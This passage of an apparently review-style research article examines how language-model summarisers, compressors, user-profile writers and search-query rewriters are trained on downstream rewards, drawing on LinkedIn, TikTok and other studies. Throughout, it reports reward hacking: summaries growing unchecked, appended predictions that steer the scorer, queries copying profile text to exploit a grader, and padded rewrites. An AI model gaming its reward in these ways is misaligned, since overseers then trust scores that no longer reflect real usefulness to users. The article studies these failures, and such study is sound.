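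Task-only training raised the reward, but the assistant did worse with the resulting record than with none. More feedback on the same score would not obviously have helped. MemAgent's method came within 0.02 of MaxIM on the reward but was 0.34 behind it on satisfaction. Its record also earned a much higher reward than the one trained only on prediction and grounding, but lower satisfaction. A proxy that reverses the order of two policies is misspecified in the strict sense that Skalse and colleagues use.

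By the looser definition, the case is less certain. MaxIM came first on both measures, so the results don't prove that the record that scores best under this reward would be bad. MaxIM also spent the last quarter of its training on the task reward alone. Its extra rewards seem to have led it to one of several solutions that earned nearly the same task reward, and the assistant could use that one more easily. Sparse feedback may also have contributed.

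The most plausible fault in the reward is that it scored only the last record of each conversation, although the assistant had relied on a record at nearly every turn. Jeong and colleagues argue that task-only training therefore did not penalise early guesses that misled the assistant. They cite the rates of contradicted claims as support, but those rates describe the final records, and the untrained summariser had a higher rate but did less damage. At turn 5, the judge also considered the task-only records more truthful than the untrained summariser's in 70.5% of comparisons. The published measurements therefore show that the reward missed something important, but they do not establish what.

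Simple omission doesn't explain why satisfaction fell with the task-only record, which had more supported claims than the untrained one and a smaller share of false ones. At the end of the conversations, the judge also rated the task-only records as more useful than MaxIM's, relative to the untrained ones (79.8% against 73.8%). A person who inspected only the records would probably have wrongly chosen the task-only one.

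The effects are also small, and no real users took part. A loss of 0.30 on a ten-point scale is statistically significant, but MaxIM's gain of 0.05 means little by itself. In conversations that lasted at least ten turns without a record, where memory should matter most, the differences were −0.37 for task-only training and +0.11 for MaxIM.

### Rewarding reconstruction

A reward can avoid the final task altogether. Zhang and colleagues trained SumOne, a summariser with 2 billion parameters, to write summaries from which another model can rebuild the history. Training repeats these steps:

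1. The summariser reads the old part of an agent's history and writes a summary.
2. The system splits that history into blocks of about 512 tokens and hides a random half of them.
3. A frozen model tries to write out the hidden blocks, using the summary and the blocks it can still see.
4. A judge scores each attempt for recall (how much of the hidden content it recovered) and precision (how much of the attempt is true).

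The reward is

reward = average over the hidden blocks of (recall + precision) − λ · (length of summary / maximum length)

If recall averages 0.6, precision averages 0.8, the summary uses half of its maximum length, and λ is 0.1, the reward is 0.6 + 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.35. Using another tenth of the maximum length subtracts 0.01, so a new passage of that length raises the reward only if it adds more than 0.01 to the sum of recall and precision.

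The design resembles the Summary Loop's fill-in test and shares one of its weaknesses. The model that fills the gaps sees part of the source, but the later agent does not. A fact that appears in one block is hidden half of the time, while a fact in two blocks is completely hidden only about a quarter of the time. The summary therefore gets less credit for the repeated fact, although people often repeat things because they matter. The reward also measures how much text the summary helps to recover, not how much a later step will need that text.

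It still worked better than asking a judge for an overall rating. Zhang and colleagues trained the same starting model on the same data with the same length penalty, and changed only the source of the score. DeepSearchQA consists of questions that require long web searches, SWE-bench Verified of real software bugs, and LongMemEval-S of questions about facts from long chat histories.

| Memory | DeepSearchQA | SWE-bench Verified | LongMemEval-S |
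|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Untrained summariser | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Trained on a judge's overall rating | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Trained on reconstruction (SumOne) | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.47 |

SumOne's scores on the two agent tasks were within 0.04 of those with the full history, at about a quarter of the cost or less. Training on the judge's rating also helped with both tasks, but it damaged general memory. The score fell from 0.51 to 0.14 on questions that combine facts from several chat sessions, although it rose from 0.24 to 0.71 on questions about facts that had changed. The judge may have preferred summaries that gave the latest facts and left out earlier details, though Zhang and colleagues don't publish examples that would confirm this. Anyone who tested the summariser only on search and coding would have concluded that this reward was just a weaker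 version of the other.

SumOne also got worse on the multi-session questions, where its score fell from 0.51 to 0.41. Its overall score on LongMemEval-S is far below the 0.77 achieved with the full history. A task-independent reward therefore doesn't guarantee that the summaries will work well for every task.

Changing the length penalty produced the same pattern. When Zhang and colleagues doubled λ from 0.1 to 0.2, the search score fell only from 0.48 to 0.45, but the LongMemEval-S score fell from 0.47 to 0.38, below that of the untrained summariser. Only the size of the penalty changed, which makes this one of the clearest results on length penalties for an intermediate text. The shorter summaries lost information that mattered much more for questions about past conversations than for search.

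### Training the agent and its summaries together

Li, Hou and colleagues first measured how much a better summary can help a coding agent. They kept the agent the same and had three different models write its summaries, without training any of them. The agent solved 49.0% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks with the weakest summariser, 50.5% when it wrote its own summaries, and 55.5% with the strongest. This experiment compared models rather than rewards.

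They then used reinforcement learning to train the agent's actions and summaries together. The only reward was for solving the task, with no score for the summary and no length penalty. In a comparison run, the agent still wrote and used summaries, but training updated the model only on its other actions.

| Model and test | Before training | Summary tokens ignored | Summary tokens trained |
|---|---|---|---|
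| GLM-4.7-Flash, SWE-bench Verified | 50.5% | 54.5% | 56.0% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 13.5% | 12.4% | 20.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, SWE-bench Verified | 59.8% | 64.5% | 66.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 21.3% | 21.7% | 26.2% |

The larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, wrote steadily longer and more detailed summaries when training included them, but its summaries shrank when training ignored them. No reward had acted on the summary tokens in the second case, so the shrinkage must have been a side effect of changing the model's other behaviour, which the same weights produce. The remedy here was to apply the task reward to the summaries too, though a team that noticed them getting shorter during such a run might well blame that reward.

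The longer summaries were somewhat better by other measures. A Claude model graded summaries from 79 tasks on a scale of 0 to 5. The fully trained agent's summaries averaged 3.52, and those of an agent trained without using summaries averaged 3.30. The largest difference was in how faithfully they preserved the task's requirements (4.00 against 3.67). The weaker summaries often misreported something instead of omitting it. For example, one described an old database failure as the current state of the tests, although a later run had succeeded, and the agent kept trying to fix a problem that no longer existed.

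Changes to the algorithm mattered as much as any other change. The full method weights every token equally in the loss. When the researchers removed this rule, GLM-4.5-Air's score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 66.4% to 60.0%, almost exactly its starting score. When they instead stopped adjusting the credit of early summaries for their distance from the final result, the score fell to 63.0%. The reward was the same in all three runs, so a poor result from a downstream reward isn't good evidence that the reward is wrong.

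### Rewarding only the correct answer

*Less Is More* (Cui, Weng and colleagues, 2026) uses the purest downstream reward in this group. It trains a model with 1.5 billion parameters to compress five retrieved passages for a frozen reader with 14 billion. The reward combines exact match and F1 on the reader's answer, with no term for the length or accuracy of the summary.

The compressor first learned to imitate a larger model's summaries, and was then trained with reinforcement learning. In the first stage, when the reader had answered correctly without any passages but did worse with a summary, the compressor learned to output an empty text. The table shows exact-match scores, with the number of tokens the reader received in brackets.

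| Questions | All five passages | Compressor after imitation | Compressor after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 38.03 (712) | 34.18 (58) | 41.02 (46) |
| TriviaQA | 64.10 (715) | 60.31 (53) | 65.63 (32) |
| HotpotQA | 32.99 (737) | 28.96 (56) | 33.67 (36) |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 29.64 (766) | 30.25 (52) | 36.72 (49) |

With no length penalty, reinforcement learning made the summaries between 6% and 40% shorter, and the answers improved on all four sets, so most of the deleted text evidently wasn't helping. In a separate test, the researchers mixed three relevant passages with seven random ones. The reader scored 35.21 with all ten passages and 38.19 with the compressed version, which suggests that irrelevant text was making its answers worse. The compressor may also have learned to work out the answer itself and state it plainly, which would help explain why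 the reader scored seven points higher with the compressed version than with the full passages on 2WikiMultihopQA.

This compressor has a major advantage over an agent's memory because it receives the question before it compresses the passages. It can drop everything irrelevant to that question, and if the user asks something new, the system can retrieve the passages again. An agent that discards its history does not know what later questions will require and cannot recover what it discarded.

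In one published example, a summary earned the full reward despite containing a false statement. The question was when the United States stopped drafting men for the Vietnam War. The trained compressor gave the correct year, 1973, and the reader answered correctly. But the compressor also wrote that the draft system was "later updated to include draft priority numbers". The passages describe a drawing for such numbers in February 1972, so the numbers existed before 1973. The error did not affect the reader's answer.

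### New tasks and other reader models

A summariser may do well in these tests because it keeps generally useful information, or because it has adapted to one reader and one kind of question. Some of the experiments distinguish these explanations better than others.

Jeong and colleagues tested on new papers with unseen questions, so their scores measure how well the summariser prepares for requests it couldn't know in advance. However, the same procedure wrote the training and test questions, and the reader was the same model throughout. Their dialogue experiment, in which task-only training failed, is more informative about a change of objective because the reward measured the accuracy of a record, while the test measured the record's effect on a conversation.

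Zhang and colleagues ran the most thorough test of whether summaries work for other agent models. Without further training, SumOne wrote summaries for four of them, including GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on both search and coding. In all eight combinations, the agents did better with SumOne's summaries than with their own. Compared with using the full history, they did worse in six combinations, by 0.02 to 0.08, and better in two, including search with GPT-6 Luna, where the score was 0.46 with SumOne and 0.38 with the full history. One of the four models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had also judged the reconstructions during training, but the reward never depended on how well an agent used a summary. The LongMemEval-S result shows the limit of this independence, because SumOne was trained on search and coding histories and tested on personal conversations.

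The agent in *CompactionRL* reads its own summaries, and Li, Hou and colleagues did not give the trained agent's summaries to a different agent. The summaries could therefore work very well for any agent, or mainly for the one that wrote them. The training data came from software repair, so the gains on Terminal-Bench show some transfer between coding tasks.

The answer-rewarded compressor transferred well to a new reader and a new dataset, despite its narrow reward. When Cui and colleagues replaced the reader with Llama-3.1-8B, a model from a different family, it still scored higher with the compressed passages than with the full ones on all four sets of questions. A compressor trained only on Natural Questions scored 32.15 on HotpotQA, compared with 33.67 for one trained on HotpotQA itself. In both tests, though, the compressor received each question before writing its summary. To find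 out what the reward had taught it to discard, the researchers would have had to ask a second question about the same passages and have the reader answer it from the first summary.

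## Evidence from job search and recommendation systems

A job platform has to use one summary of a member for job postings that haven't been written yet, so it can't give those postings to its summariser in advance. But companies log what users click, skip and apply for, and several have used these logs to compute rewards, trained rewriters on those rewards, and used the rewriters for millions of people.

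### LinkedIn's member summaries

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning*, describe a summariser with 1.7 billion parameters. It reads about 5,000 tokens on each LinkedIn member, including their profile, job applications and searches, and writes a short description. During training, a much larger frozen model, the scorer, uses only this description to predict how the member responded to certain job postings. The log contains the right answer. The researchers compared three rewards:

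| Reward | What the scorer predicts | How the reward is calculated |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Whether the member applied for one job | 1 if right, 0 if wrong |
| Log-probability | Whether the member applied for one job | Log odds of the right answer, limited to between −4 and 6 |
| Ranking | The order of five jobs, from most to least appealing | NDCG, with more weight on lists where the member's actions varied |

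Suppose a member applied for a job. If the scorer gives this a probability of 90%, the log-probability reward is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. At 99%, it is about 4.6. The correct-answer reward is 1 in both cases, so only the log-probability reward encourages the summariser to make the scorer more confident in a prediction that is already correct.

The limits on this reward may add to the problem. A prediction with more than 99.75% confidence gets a reward of 6 when it is right but only -4 when it is wrong. Half of the training examples were applications, so a text that made the scorer extremely confident but no more accurate than chance would get an average reward of 1, compared with 0 for a text that left it undecided. Arora and colleagues chose the limits by experiment to stop extreme values from dominating training, and they don't discuss this side effect.

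### The "selection effect"

Arora and colleagues report that the log-probability reward caused a "selection effect", in which the summaries focused on the member's job-seeking activity and took little from other sources. They attribute this to a few decisive clues making the scorer much more confident, while subtler information barely changes its prediction.

The published example describes a system administrator, with invented details. The untrained model's summary has 38 words and mentions Linux, Azure, network administration and 3.5 years of experience. The log-probability summary has about 120 words but mentions none of these, and it repeats in several ways that the member applies for cloud and database jobs.

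The average scores tell a different story. GPT-o1 rated the summaries, and people checked its ratings.

| Reward | Accuracy | Coverage | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 89.5% | 80.7% | 94% |
| Log-probability | 84.7% | 80.1% | 75% |
| Ranking | 89% | 78.7% | 96% |

Coverage was only 0.6 points lower with the log-probability reward than with the correct-answer reward. It was lowest with the ranking reward, for which the researchers report no selection effect. The rewards differed clearly in accuracy and conciseness, so the measured faults are unsupported statements and repetition rather than lost content.

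However, coverage here means the share of input sources the summary reflects, not the share of facts it keeps. A summary with one vague phrase from the profile and five sentences about applications could score as well as a balanced one. The table therefore neither confirms nor refutes the claim of lost content. It also has no row for the untrained summariser, so it can't show whether training raised or lowered coverage.

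All three trained summaries in the example also left out the member's 3.5 years of experience, which the researchers don't mention. That detail could matter for a job that requires five years. One example can't establish a pattern, though, and two of the trained summaries usefully added the companies that interested the member.

### Runaway length and appended predictions

In the same project, summaries trained without any control on length grew so quickly that Arora and colleagues stopped the run early. They call this reward hacking and suggest that a longer text is more likely to contain something that raises the score. They trained with Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by output length, so the bias from that division is an unlikely cause.

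Asking for two or three sentences slowed the growth in summary length but didn't stop it. The researchers then subtracted 0.00001 × (length − 150)² from the reward for any summary over 150 tokens. The penalty is 0.025 at 200 tokens and about 1.2 at 500. Lengths settled at around 150 tokens.

The penalty probably had less effect on the summaries trained with the log-probability reward. That reward varies by up to 10 points and the correct-answer reward by 1, and the researchers report only one weight for the penalty. If they used it for both, the penalty for repetition was smaller relative to the log-probability reward, which may help explain the low conciseness score.

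Some summaries also ended with a prediction. One description of a warehouse manager had an extra paragraph headed "Relevance Ranking", which listed four suitable jobs. The model had not been instructed to add this. Such a list can steer the scorer towards the right answer even when the member's data gives little support for that answer. Arora and colleagues therefore gave a reward of −1 to any summary with more than one paragraph, and report that this was enough to keep the summaries grounded.

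But the rule only bans a format, so a summariser can still put the same kind of prediction in an ordinary sentence. The log-probability example is a single paragraph that ends by calling the relevance score for cloud and database jobs "extremely high". Such predictions aren't always harmful, since a sound guess about suitable jobs could help the system rank them. The researchers consider the lists a possible new feature, but had no reliable way to check them for every member.

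The summariser also added information that wasn't in a member's profile. From only a teacher's current role and education, it inferred skills in leadership, public speaking and Microsoft Office. These skills are plausible, and Arora and colleagues present such inferences as a benefit for members with sparse profiles.

### Better predictions and more applications

The summaries were useful despite these faults. Arora and colleagues gave them to LinkedIn's click-prediction model in place of its usual hand-made text features. The table shows AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen clicked job above one the member didn't click. Guessing would score 0.5.

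| Text given to the click predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Hand-made features | 0.743 |
| Untrained model's summary | 0.743 |
| Source text, 750 tokens | 0.747 |
| Summary trained on ranking | 0.749 |
| Summary trained on correct answers | 0.769 |
| The same summary, first three lines only | 0.759 |
| The same summary, first two lines only | 0.747 |

The untrained summary brought no improvement, so the gain came from training. The gain also held when a different reader model replaced the one used to compute the reward. Keeping only the first two lines removed most of the gain, which means the later lines contained information the click predictor could use. The comparison with the source text is less informative, because 750 tokens is a small part of the average member's 5,000. The researchers report no AUC for the log-probability summaries, so it is unknown how much the selection effect hurt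 click prediction.

In a two-week live test, the job ranker that used summaries had a click-through rate 1.48% higher than the ranker that used hand-made features. Applications rose by 1.2%, and the ratio of dismissed jobs to applications fell by 1.8%. All three changes are relative.

A summary adds less when the reader model has other information about the member. In *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (Borisyuk, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2026), a click model that already received profile text and recent activity improved only from 0.6730 to 0.6772 when the researchers added a member summary. The small gain makes sense, although the two papers use different models and data. An omission from the summary should also do less harm in such a model, as in Ma and colleagues' search system.

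### What engagement data leaves out

LinkedIn's log contains members' reactions to the jobs the platform showed them. Suppose a member trained as a nurse, took a long break from work and has recently applied for shop jobs. A summary that omits the nursing qualification can still predict the next shop application correctly and earn the full reward. If the ranker then shows this member only shop jobs, the log will never contain a response to a nursing job that could reveal the mistake. Next month's log will contain even more shop applications, and the click-through rate may well go up.

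The averages from the live test can't rule this out, because total applications can rise while some members see fewer suitable jobs. To measure the harm, LinkedIn could restore omitted qualifications for a random sample of members, show them the resulting jobs, and compare what they apply for and which jobs they get.

Even a recorded click or application is only a proxy for what the member wants, because an application that leads nowhere still counts as a success in this reward. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026) states that platforms can observe user satisfaction only through sparse and noisy behaviour over days or weeks. *Quality Over Clicks* (2026), on search suggestions for online shopping, warns that training directly on clicks may favour suggestions that are attractive but unhelpful. It instead uses a language model to grade whether each suggestion is factual, usable and informative.

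Asking people about their own summaries can reveal omissions that click logs don't. Twenty LinkedIn employees rated theirs and gave average scores of 4.0 out of 5 for content and 4.05 for accuracy. One pointed out that the summary didn't say their governance experience was in e-commerce, where governance may differ from other industries. The employee called this omission minor. But twenty employees of a technology company are a poor sample of the people an omission could hurt most, such as those returning to work after a long break.

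### Do summaries work for other tasks?

The best evidence on this question comes from older work by Wu and colleagues. Their user summaries from 2024 improved results on 16 of 19 tests that were not part of the reward. Wu and colleagues also tried changing the task that provided the reward, and the table shows the relative changes in results from the untrained summariser on film data.

| Task used for the reward | Next film | Favourite genre | Rating of a film |
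|---|---|---|---|
| Next film | +18.5% | +5.7% | +3.1% |
| Favourite genre | −7.4% | +24.6% | +1.8% |
| Rating of a film | −2.8% | +7.4% | +8.0% |

Performance on each task improved most when that task provided the reward. Training to predict the next film helped with all three tasks, while training on genres or ratings made predictions of the next film worse than no training. The good result on 16 of 19 tests therefore depended partly on the choice of reward task. Wu and colleagues recommend a reward task that requires information about both a user's preferences and the order of their activities.

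The untrained summariser is also a weak baseline. The reader model scored 0.910 at naming users' favourite genres from the full viewing history and 0.818 from the trained summaries. With a carefully written prompt, an untrained summariser reached 0.899, so most of the useful genre information could fit in a summary, but training to predict the next film hadn't preserved it. For books and local businesses, however, the reader model predicted both the next activity and the favourite category better from the trained summaries than from the full history.

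The length reward probably explains only part of the shortening. Each token above the target reduced the reward by 0.003, but the bonus for being below it was capped at 0.0001, so a summary one token under the target already received the maximum. Summaries of visits to local businesses still shrank from 260 tokens to 133, against a target of 242. Because lengths vary, staying somewhat below the target would help avoid the penalty, but this probably doesn't explain a gap of 109 tokens. A more likely cause is that training removed repetition and text copied from the history, both of which were common in the untrained summaries. When the researchers varied the target, longer summaries generally led to better predictions.

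Some trained summaries also contained stock phrases, such as "I am always up for a good recommendation". *Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization* (Tan, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) used a reward that discourages such phrases. It represented each user profile and product as a list of numbers. The reward is higher when a user's profile is close to the product they chose next, and when that product is closer to this profile than to other users' profiles. If every user had the same profile, no profile could score well on the second comparison. The model that wrote the profiles was trained only on clothing purchases, but its profiles also improved recommendations of books, electronics, sports goods and local businesses.

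### Queries copied from a profile

LinkedIn's query generator has almost the opposite task to its summariser, because it is meant to leave out personal details. In *Designing Reward Signals for Portable Query Generation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model turns a member's profile into a short job-search query. The query should be "portable", meaning it keeps the role and perhaps the seniority and field, but drops employers, dates and exact locations. A query that named the member's current employer would mostly return jobs there.

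The reward came directly from an 8-billion-parameter model that graded each query from 1 to 5 using a written rubric. An early rubric didn't penalise copying, and the policy learned to copy text from the profile. Its queries averaged 105.9 characters, compared with 14.1 before reinforcement learning. An independent judge, a larger model from another family, scored them at −0.646 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.595 for the queries from before reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues also saw copying in search-query rewriters, where it was a safe choice, but here it defeated the purpose of the task.

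Liu and colleagues rewrote the rubric to cover portability and conciseness, among other things. They also added a rule that gives a query the lowest reward, −1, if it copies six consecutive words or a date range from the profile.

| Training | Independent judge's score | Characters per query |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.595 | 14.1 |
| GRPO, early rubric | −0.646 | 105.9 |
| GRPO, new rubric | 0.559 | 17.1 |
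| GRPO, new rubric and copying rule | 0.706 | 17.2 |
| RLOO, new rubric | 0.688 | 17.2 |
| REINFORCE++, new rubric | 0.702 | 16.7 |

The new rubric stopped the wholesale copying, and the rule added another 0.147. RLOO and REINFORCE++, two algorithms that don't rescale rewards within each small group, did about as well without the rule and showed no copying.

Liu and colleagues suspect that GRPO amplified occasional mistakes by the grader. Suppose three good queries each get a 4 and a copied one gets a 5. Their rewards are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. GRPO divides by the standard deviation and gives the copied query an advantage of 1.73, just as it would if the other three had scored −1. RLOO gives it an advantage of 0.5, the actual difference in reward.

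This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is incomplete. Queries averaged about 17 characters with or without the rule, which is usually too short for six words, so copies that long must have been rare even without the rule. Liu and colleagues don't report how often GRPO copied under the new rubric. Their margin of error, about 0.03, accounts for the choice of test profiles but not for differences between training runs.

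The grader used in training overstated the benefit. It measured an improvement of 0.265 for the best GRPO version, 2.4 times the 0.111 measured by the independent judge. Some of the difference may come from the independent judge's stricter rubric, which also penalised queries that reported the role as missing when the profile clearly stated one.

### A video-search rewriter that grew too long

In *CoRe* (2026), Wen, Sun and colleagues describe a rewriter for TikTok's video search. It combines the user's query with the last video they watched, and the company retrains it every week. The reward uses the live relevance model, which also helps rank the results. The reward is high when this model scores the rewritten query as more relevant to videos that users clicked than to videos they ignored or to random ones.

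During a pilot, the rewrites grew longer week by week while the reward scores improved. Wen and colleagues found that the rewriter was adding phrases to cover several things the user might have meant. The relevance model gave slightly higher scores to texts that shared more words with a video, and clicked videos tended to match more of these meanings. The reward also scored only the first 30 tokens, because the live system cut off the rest, so it did not penalise rewrites for exceeding the limit.

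The researchers responded by adding a small penalty that multiplies the reward by (25/length)^0.05 for rewrites longer than 25 tokens, and by a further 0.98 if the limit cuts them off. A truncated rewrite loses only about 2.9% of its reward. They then trained the model on the same week of data with and without the penalty. The penalty reduced the average length from 27.56 tokens to 22.89 and the share of truncated rewrites from 82% to 38%.

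The overall reward, which the researchers define to include the penalty, rose from 1.334 to 1.352. Having fewer truncated rewrites would account for nearly all of the increase, so long and short rewrites seem to have earned about the same reward before the penalty. That would explain why such a small penalty had such a large effect. Relevance to clicked videos, which includes no penalty, rose from 0.374 to 0.394. This doesn't fit the hedging explanation well, because removing phrases that had raised this score should have lowered it. But one week of training isn't enough to tell whether that explanation is right.

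A weekly check now compares each new version with the current one. Three reward scores must improve, and four other measures, including length and the share of truncated rewrites, must stay within set limits. Over five months, 16 of 20 versions passed. Three of the four failures were due to the other measures, not the reward scores.

The reward for a shopping-search rewriter at JD.com favors brevity much more strongly. In *Relevance Matters* (2026), Dai, Zhang and colleagues multiply the reward by the length of the original query divided by the length of the rewrite, to discourage long outputs and rewrites that simply add terms. If nothing else changes, halving the length of a rewrite doubles its reward. Shortening "Kappa school bag" to "school bag" would therefore raise the reward if the search results stayed the same. The main safeguard against dropping the brand name is another part of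 the reward, which measures whether the products found are relevant to the original query.

Wen and colleagues tested what happens when the ranker has to rely on the rewrite. TikTok normally adds the rewrite's relevance score to the ranking alongside the score for the original query. When the researchers replaced the original score with the rewrite's score in the final ranking stage, some engagement measures improved. But irrelevant results became more common when the rewriter had misjudged what the user wanted, because the ranker could no longer use the original query to compensate. The researchers didn't measure how much of the user's meaning the rewrites keep.
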